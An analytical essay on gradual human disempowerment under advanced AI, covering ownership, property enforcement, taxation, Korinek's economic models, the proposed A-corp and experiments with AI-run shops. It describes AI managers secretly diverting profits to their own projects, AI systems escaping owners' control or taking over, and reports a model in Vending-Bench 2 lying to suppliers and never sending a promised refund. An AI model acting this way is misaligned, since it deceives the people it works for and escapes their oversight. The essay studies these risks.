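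One part of Trammell and Patel's argument makes it less clear whether human owners stay in command. The fortunes that grow fastest belong to people who start out rich, save patiently, and can bind their heirs to do the same. A trust that forbids heirs to spend its money will outgrow a family fortune they are free to spend. If nobody can change the trust's rules and an AI system invests its money, the trust is much like the AI-run foundation in the earlier example. American law generally requires foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets a year, but a foundation earning a 20% return would still grow by about 15%.

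### Do leaders command the institutions they head?

In a reply to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit says he thinks the person nominally in charge of a state or large company is often closer to a servant of the institution. He rejects the idea that a few dozen people control it. A company or ministry that trains AI systems will train them to serve its own interests, which may differ from those of anyone who works there.

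He illustrates this with a dilemma about the American government. If its AI systems are loyal to the government as a whole, officials may end up only approving decisions that the systems make. If the systems are loyal to the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, which both the state and the citizens would resist. That resistance might succeed and leave the country with AI systems that answer to no one in particular.

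Kulveit illustrates how people can gradually lose power with the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the 13th century. The king once had a large say in these taxes and could spend the money. Officials still collect it in the king's name, but he no longer has much say. Similarly, AI systems might collect income in the name of human owners who have little influence over how it is used.

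A commenter objects that British kings lost power through violence and the fear of it, not through a quiet drift. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was overthrown a few decades later. After the French Revolution, British kings had good reason to give up their remaining powers when Parliament asked. In the comparable AI scenario, systems would seize some countries by force and the others would surrender, which looks more like an ordinary AI takeover. The kings' power also went to other people, so the example shows that rulers can keep their titles after losing power, but it doesn't show that a society can end up with nobody in command.

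Davidson asks why officials wouldn't notice that the government's AI was pushing them aside and change its instructions. He also asks why a system loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people. One possible answer to the first question is that Congress and the president, distrusting each other, would each reject a system loyal to the other and compromise on one that neither could easily redirect. But they could also agree to let the two of them redirect it jointly.

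In a scenario about governments or companies, it helps to know who can change the AI's instructions and whether they can do it without the AI's cooperation. We can't infer either from the fact that, for example, the president is still in office.

### What competition punishes

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push managers aside. Mowshowitz argues that owners will have to step aside too, even if their AI is obedient, because the best way to get something done will be to give an AI system that goal and let it gather resources without interference. This argument doesn't distinguish between spending the profits and supervising the AI, either of which might put an owner at a competitive disadvantage.

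Suppose two firms start with $100 each and earn 20% a year. Firm A pays out 40% of its profit, so it grows by 12% a year. Firm B keeps all of its profit and grows by 20%.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Total paid to owners over 20 years | $576 | $0 |
| Size after 20 years | $965 | $3,834 |
| Share of the two firms' combined size | 20% | 80% |
| Payout in year 21 if it pays out 40% of profit | $77 | $307 |

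Firm B is now about four times as large as Firm A. Its owners have gone without dividends for 20 years, but if they can vote for a payout in year 21, they can still reclaim what they gave up. Firm A's owners have a smaller share of the economy, although they have received $576 in dividends and hold a firm almost ten times its original size. So far, the more patient owners have overtaken the less patient ones, and people still control both firms.

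Firm B's owners lose only if the scenario adds a further assumption. The firm's AI managers might ignore their vote, so that the owners never get the money they waited 20 years for. Or the owners might never dare to take the money, because a third firm that pays its owners nothing would then outgrow theirs. In an ordinary market, they would lose only part of their market share. Falling behind could be much worse for a country if a faster-growing one can conquer it. An author who relies on competition should therefore explain why falling behind is dangerous.

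Davidson replies that competition gives an owner a reason to stop supervising his AI systems, but not to give up ownership of them. He can leave the daily decisions to the systems, let them make as much money as possible without ever checking with him, and still keep the profits.

His reply works if the systems hand over the money when he eventually asks for it. An owner who isn't sure they will has to pay for checks, and how far he falls behind depends on whether that cost is one-time or permanent. Suppose he and a less careful rival start with equal wealth, and the rival earns 20% a year. If permanent supervision lowers the owner's annual return from 20% to 18%, his share of their combined wealth falls from 50% to 42% after 20 years and 30% after 50 years, and it keeps falling. If he instead spends one year testing his systems before he invests, and then earns the same 20%, his share drops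 to about 45% and stays there.

Mowshowitz says his scenario requires no misalignment, but much of this dispute depends on what "misalignment" means. Kulveit thinks the danger remains even if AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He accepts that the danger would disappear if AI were aligned in a stronger sense, doing what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. Another co-author expects effective safety methods to reduce performance so much that competition stops people from using them. In that case, the owners would have misaligned systems even though somebody knows how to build better ones.

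Davidson also makes the strongest case he can against his own view. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, whose systems don't seek power but spend over 99% of what they produce on their own aims. For example, a faithful system might earn its owner $5, while an unfaithful one produces $1,000, spends $990 on its own aims and gives the owner $10. The owner is better off with the unfaithful one. If every owner chooses it, people are richer but direct only 1% of production.

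In his story, people who object to these systems use them less and fall behind, and the others come to believe that the AI's projects are a good use of resources. Leaders can't easily agree to stop, because each side would have to inspect the other's AI to trust it, and an inspection could reveal valuable secrets. Even if they trusted each other, they might disagree about how to divide the benefits of a deal.

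Davidson finds the story coherent but doesn't expect it to happen. He notes that cultures often change radically because older generations die, which they might not do with advanced medicine. One of Kulveit's co-authors replies that most old people lose influence well before they die, as they leave work and lose touch, and that the paper predicts this loss of influence for almost everyone.

### What enforces a property right

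The owners' vote in year 21 matters only if somebody can enforce it. When a company refuses to pay a dividend it owes, a shareholder can sue. If the company ignores the court, officers can seize its assets, with help from the police if someone resists. In an extreme case, the government can send soldiers. People now do all of this, and many of them have savings or a home that the same laws protect.

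Trammell and Patel's conclusions depend on these arrangements. Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, grants that extreme inequality follows from their premises, but says that some of the most important ones are unstated, namely that people remain the main holders of capital, control their own decisions, and have their property claims respected indefinitely. He quotes Yudkowsky, who compares relying on legal titles against a superintelligence to waving a handwritten claim of ownership at the sea. The technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it odd that AI could become so capable and still be subject to human control and the property laws of 2025.

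Trammell and Patel are a little less naive than this suggests. They say they only want to explore what follows from Piketty's model if AI automates everything, and they mention that a ruling elite with a robotic army could suppress revolts without popular support. The criticism applies more strongly to readers who treat their essay as a forecast. It also covers two different dangers: an AI system that ignores the law and takes command from everyone, and a government that uses obedient robots to confiscate shares, which only moves wealth from some people to others.

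If police forces, courts and armies need few people, owners depend on whoever commands the machines. A robotic army has no sympathy for protesters or billionaires, so its commander can use it to protect a billionaire from an angry crowd or to take his company.

Losing property would also hurt people more if they had no wages to fall back on. Davidson asks why the state should matter more than it does today, since property already depends on it completely. One of Kulveit's co-authors answers that someone who can work can recover from a theft, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. If the government confiscates the shares of a household with $60,000 in wages and $10,000 in dividends, the household loses about 14% of its income, but one that gets all $70,000 from dividends loses all its income.

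In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz endorses Kulveit's prediction that people's share of capital and their capacity for violence will both fall towards zero, that threats will stop working, and that people will then lose control of the state. Trammell and Patel answer a similar worry by saying that people have power if their work is needed for production, but also if they can do enough damage that others have to take them seriously. AI could spread the ability to do damage, for example by making biological weapons easier to engineer, even while it makes workers unnecessary.

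They hope that a society could deliberately keep some power in ordinary people's hands, much as people who no longer do physical work go to the gym to stay fit. People would need enough power to demand a say in the laws, but not enough to destroy the world. They don't explain how to build such a system, and widespread access to biological weapons would be a terrible way to do it. The idea is more useful for testing scenarios in which democracy survives full automation, by asking what voters could do if the government cancelled the next election.

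### Public wealth funds

If ownership keeps people in command, a public fund like the one Imas proposes should protect everyone by giving each citizen a stake.

Suppose AI companies are worth $10 trillion, earn 20% of that in profit each year and pay out half of the profit. A fund that owns 30% of the companies receives $300 billion a year, or $1,000 for each of 300 million citizens. The fund's managers cast 30% of the votes at shareholder meetings. If an AI system decides how to vote and the managers merely approve its decisions, the payments can continue for years after the citizens have lost any say in what the companies do.

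The fund would keep people in command only if citizens or their representatives could replace its managers, set the payout and change the instructions of any AI that votes its shares. Courts would have to enforce these powers, even against the government, because anyone who captures the fund gets all of its votes at once. In a related argument for keeping capital in many hands, Trammell and Patel write that if the only aim were to share income equally, the state might as well own everything and benefit from the economies of scale.

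### Wide share ownership

Davidson suggests that the state tax AI, give everyone some of the money and require them to invest it. People could spend only the returns each year. Once they had their capital, their income wouldn't depend on further redistribution. Trammell and Patel similarly suggest that a spending limit might be necessary to stop poorer people from using up the assets that they and their descendants will need forever.

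A government would probably find it harder to confiscate 300 million accounts unnoticed than to change the rules of one fund. But even when ownership is spread widely, if nearly everyone lets the same AI adviser vote their shares, that adviser, or whoever sets its instructions, can control the companies. Shareholders would need a real choice between advisers, the ability to overrule them, and the right to move their money out of a company even if they aren't allowed to spend it.

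They would also need access to good investments. If small investors earn 10% while large private investors earn 12%, the small investors' share of total wealth will shrink even if they spend nothing. Trammell and Patel suggest making it easier for small investors to pool their money, or for fast-growing firms to sell shares to the public.

### Taxation

Trammell and Patel mainly propose a high, progressive tax on capital, preferably worldwide. They think it should be easier to justify under full automation, as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to let people keep much of their earnings to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited capital as less deserved than wages.

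The tax would also be easier to avoid. Suppose investors have $100 in each of two countries, and one raises its tax. They leave their existing machines in place but put all new investment in the other country. At a 5% return, the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the high-tax one after a little over eight years. At a 100% return, it has three times as much after one year. (This ignores tax payments and wear on the machines.) Trammell and Patel worry that a country that attracts enough capital could soon outgrow the rest of the world and threaten anyone who tried to punish it.

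Mowshowitz thinks the major powers could impose such a tax on Earth if they wanted to, since governments already know how to restrict capital movements. He also thinks a very small tax could support everyone. If the economy grew a hundredfold, a 1% tax would raise as much as the whole economy produces today. But he questions whether voters would still be among the major powers once they had no economic or military weight. If they weren't, he says, support for people without capital would be charity.

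Collecting the tax could be difficult too. Mowshowitz points out that almost all income might come from AI in some way, and that an AI system could use a willing person as a front. People would therefore need to keep the power to set the tax, inspect the accounts with tools they trust, and have enough force to collect from an owner who has his own robots. Any hopeful scenario that relies on taxation should cover what happens if the largest taxpayer refuses to pay.

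## Check whether AI systems could become the customers

So far, people have supplied the money that keeps production going, as workers, shareholders or taxpayers. In some scenarios, AI systems do the buying as well. To assess these scenarios, a reader needs to know whether an economy could run without human consumers and how AI systems would get money to spend.

### Firms that sell only to each other

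In 2016, Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published *Ascended Economy?* on Slate Star Codex. The essay starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers have families to feed, its chief executive wants a yacht, and the batteries end up in a car that takes a child to soccer practice. Then software and robots replace the inventor, the workers and the chief executive. An investment fund run by an algorithm buys the company, which now sells its batteries for use in trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If every company changed this way, the economy could keep opening mines and building factories, and would show all the usual signs of growth. Alexander calls the result "utterly pointless". Critch's 2021 production web has a similar structure.

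Alexander himself raises the main objection, which is that demand from companies ultimately depends on people. Companies buy steel to make things they can sell. The first companies sold to people and later ones sold to those companies, so even a long supply chain ends with someone who wants a car. If the car buyers disappeared, orders for batteries would stop, and then orders for lithium. Ownership also depends on people, because one fund can own another, but people put up the money for the first.

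He considers a few ways the chain could stop depending on people. This might happen by accident. Suppose a robot maker accepts either money or cheap steel for its robots, and a steel company accepts either money or cheap robots for its steel. The two could keep trading and growing forever, even if nobody else wanted either product. But their owners would get no dividends and could end the loop by changing one rule, so it would last only if the owners had already lost control of their companies or weren't paying attention.

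The chain of suppliers might also drift away from serving the person whose demand started it. If each of 100 suppliers put 99% of its effort into what its buyer needed, only about 37% (0.99^100) of the last supplier's effort would still serve that person. Alexander's real example is a proposal to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London, so that traders could exploit the time light takes to cross the Atlantic. The arithmetic probably overstates the danger, because buyers don't like paying for things they don't need, so drift should build up mainly where they can't tell that they are.

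Finally, somebody might deliberately make AI systems customers by setting up something like the AI-run foundation mentioned earlier. Alexander's version is an automated charity that supports mathematical research. He isn't very worried, because such a charity is only as powerful as its share of the money. If it directs 0.1% of the economy, people still direct the rest.

Alexander did not expect an ascended economy to happen. He thought superintelligence would probably take off inside a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it.

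### What makes a system a customer

Though small, the charity is a counterexample to the objection's assumption that final demand can come only from people. A system that holds resources and spends them on its own aims also creates final demand.

Two data centres could have identical invoices for chips and electricity but serve different customers. One rents its computers to film studios, so it closes if people stop watching films. The other belongs to an AI system whose goal is to prove theorems. As long as the system has money, it keeps ordering chips, which gives the chip factory, the power station and the copper mine work that no person asked for.

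Korinek (2018) points out in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* that absorbing resources doesn't require consciousness or a soul. Critics sometimes answer that machines don't really want anything. That may be true, but critics still need to show that the spending would stop once people no longer wanted the results.

A better objection, from a commenter on Slate Star Codex, is that even if most of the billions of human consumers lost their place in the economy, a few million extremely rich ones would remain. The commenter also argued that AI systems would get only as much of the economy as people handed over, which would leave plenty of time to change course. Judging this objection requires numbers for how much AI systems own and how fast that amount grows.

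### Korinek's economy of people and machines

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, has developed the most explicit model. Standard economics treats people as agents who consume, and machines as objects that people invest in. Korinek's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (2019) describes both in the same terms. People and machines both supply work, and both absorb resources to maintain themselves, improve and multiply. Their numbers grow if they get more than their upkeep requires and shrink if they get less. In Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, he says that "humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," but that the economic function is the same.

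The simplest version is in Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*. Total output is

Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α).

T is land, or anything else in fixed supply. L_h and L_m are the numbers of people and machines, and A_h and A_m are how much work each person and each machine does. The exponent α is the share of output that goes to whoever owns the land.

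The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from Korinek. Let T be 100 and α be one half. A machine does four times as much work as a person, and each person or machine needs one unit of output a year as upkeep. The table shows where the economy settles:

| | No machines | People own all the land | People and AI systems own half each | AI systems own all the land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
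| People | 100 | 133 | 93 | 0 |
| AI systems | 0 | 67 | 218 | 400 |
| Output | 100 | 200 | 311 | 400 |
| Wage, as a share of a person's upkeep | 50% | 25% | 16% | 12.5% |

Output is highest in the last column, where there are no people. Korinek uses this case to reject the idea that an economy needs human demand. The machines produce electricity, chips and repairs for each other, and nothing goes unsold. But the model shows only that such an economy could function, not how the AI systems came to own the land.

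Wages fall from each column to the next, even when people own everything. In the second column, 133 people live mainly on rent, earning 100 units from it and 33 from wages. The AI systems in that column earn exactly enough to cover their upkeep. Korinek says one can read this as people owning the machines, or as the machines being "emancipated but broke". Legal freedom wouldn't make an AI system much of a customer if competition left it with only enough to cover its running costs.

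The model assumes that people multiply until they have just enough to live on, which doesn't describe rich countries. If the population stayed at 100 and people owned all the land, machines would make each person 25% better off. But if AI systems owned half the land, the economy could support only 93 people at subsistence, fewer than before machines.

Korinek's general result is that, as machines keep getting more productive, human wages and human numbers fall towards zero unless one of three conditions holds:

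- People keep all the property, and AI systems own nothing.
- AI systems have no use for any of the fixed resources that people need for their own goods.
- Human labour is essential for something that AI systems can't do without.

The second is hard to believe while farms and data centres both need land and energy. The third contradicts the usual definition of AGI, at least if AGI includes physical work. A hopeful scenario therefore has to rely mostly on the first, or on a government that achieves the same result by other means. Korinek's suggestions include paying everyone a subsistence income and reserving some resources for people. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) argue that under plausible conditions a government can compensate the losers through taxes that don't discourage production. The standard example is a land tax, which doesn't reduce the supply of land. If a government in the last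 column took all the rent and gave it to people, the economy would move back to the second column.

Korinek also tries to measure how much output machines already absorb. In the United States in 2018, household consumption was 68% of GDP and investment, which he counts as machine absorption, was 18%. He thinks the second figure is much too low because firms record most of their AI spending as a running cost. These figures don't show that machines have become customers. A tractor absorbs diesel, but the farmer buys the diesel to grow wheat. Korinek's accounts leave out whose aims the spending serves, which a risk scenario has to specify.

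### How a 1% stake becomes half

Suppose AI systems with aims of their own hold 1% of all wealth, and their wealth doubles relative to everyone else's every 3.5 years. They would hold half of all wealth after about 23 years, because the ratio of their wealth to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and has to double about 6.6 times to reach 1 to 1.

Alexander's mathematics charity, which starts with 0.1%, would need about 35 years. Starting with one-tenth as much wealth adds only 12 years, so a small share today is weak reassurance if the growth rate is right.

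The growth rate is a much more demanding assumption. Doubling every 3.5 years means growing about 22% a year faster than everyone else:

| Extra growth per year | Years for a 1% stake to reach half |
|---|---|
| 2% | 232 |
| 5% | 94 |
| 10% | 48 |
| 22% | 23 |

If everyone else's wealth grows by 5% a year, AI systems' stake has to grow by 28% a year. It isn't obvious why only AI systems would earn that much. People who can buy shares in the same companies get the same return, and they fall behind only if they spend more of it. To fall behind this fast, they would have to spend about 18% of their wealth every year. An author whose scenario has AI systems take over quickly by compounding their wealth should explain what keeps people out of the best investments, or why they spend so much.

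The example also needs several other things to hold for the whole 23 years:

- The AI systems own the stake, or control it so firmly that nobody can take it back.
- They reinvest nearly everything. If they spent 5% of their wealth each year on their aims, reaching half would take 31 years.
- No government taxes or seizes enough to stop them. Seizing half of the stake once, near the start, would delay them by only about 3.5 years. An annual tax of about 82% of their profits would hold their share at 1%.
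- They have aims of their own. An AI-run pension fund with half the world's wealth would still be buying things for pensioners.

With growth of 5% a year, people's wealth roughly triples over those 23 years, even as the AI systems' share reaches half. People's disempowerment is therefore relative, but it becomes absolute if the AI systems then use their half to outbid people for land and energy, as in Korinek's model.

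### How an AI system could come to control money

Korinek divides the ways an AI system could get resources into those within the system of property rights and those outside it. A system working within property rights might receive an endowment, as the mathematics charity does, or build up wealth by being more productive or more patient than people. It could also go outside them, using superior intelligence to extract money from people or taking resources by force. He mentions computer viruses as existing software that takes resources without paying.

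An AI system might not need to own anything to become a customer. Suppose a company makes $100 million in profit, but its AI managers report $90 million and spend the other $10 million on computing for their own projects. This could continue if the shareholders can't detect it, or if every other manager would cost them more. Economists call such gains agency rents. Korinek suggests that sufficiently intelligent machines could collect them, and reads the growing savings of technology companies as a possible early sign. That evidence is weak, since human executives also have reasons to let a company pile up cash. The AI managers would also need a reason to want the computing, such as a misaligned aim, which can arise in training.

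Software could also operate without an owner. Alexander imagines a ride-sharing app that uses a small cut of each fare to pay anyone who supplies the computing power to run the app. A government could arrest the programmer without stopping the app. The app would still be vulnerable, because the police could find its cars and drivers on public roads. It also spends its money on staying in operation, so it is closer to Korinek's broke machines than to a customer with plans of its own.

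The remaining route is a change in the law. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AI systems own property and make contracts, discussed earlier as a way to keep the peace, would also let them build up savings. Existing company law in some US states is a partial step towards this. Delaware, where many American companies register, requires directors to be human, but Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations that an algorithm can govern.

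### The A-corp

Salib and Goldstein have since worked with Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, on *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026). When thousands of copies of several AI systems work on a task and something goes wrong, a court can't easily work out which one did it. To address this, they propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name.

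The human owner gives a digital certificate to an AI manager, which can pass limited permissions to other AI systems, such as authority to spend up to $100. A public registry records who owns each A-corp and which systems may act for it. The law would eventually require AI systems to work through an A-corp whenever they take significant actions in public. If an A-corp causes harm, a court can take its assets. Its managers then have less money to pursue their goals, so they have a reason to avoid causing harm.

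The threat of a fine works easily on a manager that wants only to run a warehouse well, because it needs money to buy stock and computing power. It is harder to use on a manager whose aims differ from its owner's. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that the owner might take all the assets as dividends and close the company, but add that he might prefer to pay a good manager by letting it spend some of the money on its own goals. If an A-corp makes $1 million and its managers may spend 5% as they like, they have $50,000 of final demand. A fine can deter these managers because they have their own money to lose, and having that money also makes them customers.

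Arbel and colleagues discuss the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment. They first reply that without A-corps, there is a good chance that the profits from automation will go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and pay the money to people who lose their jobs, or to everyone. Such taxes might do less damage than taxes on human work, since AI systems may have no use for leisure. For other kinds of disempowerment, they rely on politics, since people could still vote to keep AI systems out of critical sectors or to let an A-corp grow only if it had a good record.

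This answer is reasonable for inequality but much less convincing for control. Voting for limits works only if voters still have influence over their governments, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that they lose it when governments no longer need them as workers, taxpayers or soldiers. The registry would still help in the meantime, because a government can't cap or tax AI-run companies if it doesn't know how many there are or what they own.

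Whether an A-corp's managers become customers on a large scale depends mostly on whether its human owners can withdraw the money whenever they like. If they can, the managers spend only what the owners allow. If the owners lose that power, the managers decide what the company buys, even though the registry still lists humans as its owners.

### What AI agents buy and sell now

Several experiments have put AI systems in charge of small businesses. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, while people filled the shelves. Claude ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells for $15 online, gave discounts to people who asked, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. The shop lost money, but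 newer Claude models with better tools did considerably better in a second phase later that year.

*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, simulates a vending machine business. An AI system starts with $500, pays $2 a day to operate the machine, and has to find suppliers and set prices. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But every model failed in some runs, and in one of these Claude tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

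A harder version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished it with about $8,000 on average. Andon Labs found that the model had lied to suppliers and promised a customer a refund that it never sent. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which 100 AI agents shop on behalf of customers who want, for example, a restaurant with particular dishes, and 300 others represent businesses. The buying agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a quick response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better product.

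| | Whose money? | Who set the aim? |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | The companies running the test | The same companies, which asked for a profit |
| Vending-Bench | Nobody's, because it is simulated | Andon Labs, which asked for a high balance |
| Magentic Marketplace | Nobody's, because it is simulated | The researchers, who wrote the customers' requests |

None of these AI systems was a consumer. The instructions in Project Vend called Claude the owner of the business, but it couldn't have kept the profit or spent it on something it liked. For years, companies have used software to buy things for people. The investment firm Vanguard, for example, uses algorithms to build its customers' portfolios, according to the Darden School of Business, and the customers own the shares.

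Korinek (2026), in *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, draws a useful distinction between delegated agents and autonomous actors. A delegated agent makes decisions toward an objective set by a person, as in algorithmic trading, while an autonomous actor interprets or sets its own objectives. Korinek thinks we are moving quickly from purely advisory AI to delegated agents, and that economists have barely begun to think about delegated agents or autonomous actors. Hadfield and Koh (2025) similarly consider it an open question what institutions would be needed for markets with AI agents.

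Delegated agents can still change what the economy produces. If most shoppers used agents like those in Magentic Marketplace, restaurants would spend money on replying faster instead of cooking better, even though no diner asked for that. This is a small, real version of the drift that Alexander described. It is limited because diners can notice that the food has got worse and choose another agent.

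Trade between AI systems is therefore poor evidence that people have dropped out of the economy. A million agents could trade with each other and still only be buying what their owners want. A scenario needs to show that the AI system decides what the money is for, and that the person who supplied it can no longer get it back. A good test is who keeps unspent money. If an agent with a $100 budget finds what its user wanted for $80, the remaining $20 normally goes back to the user. If the agent can keep the $20 and spend it on its own projects, it has become a customer on a very small scale.
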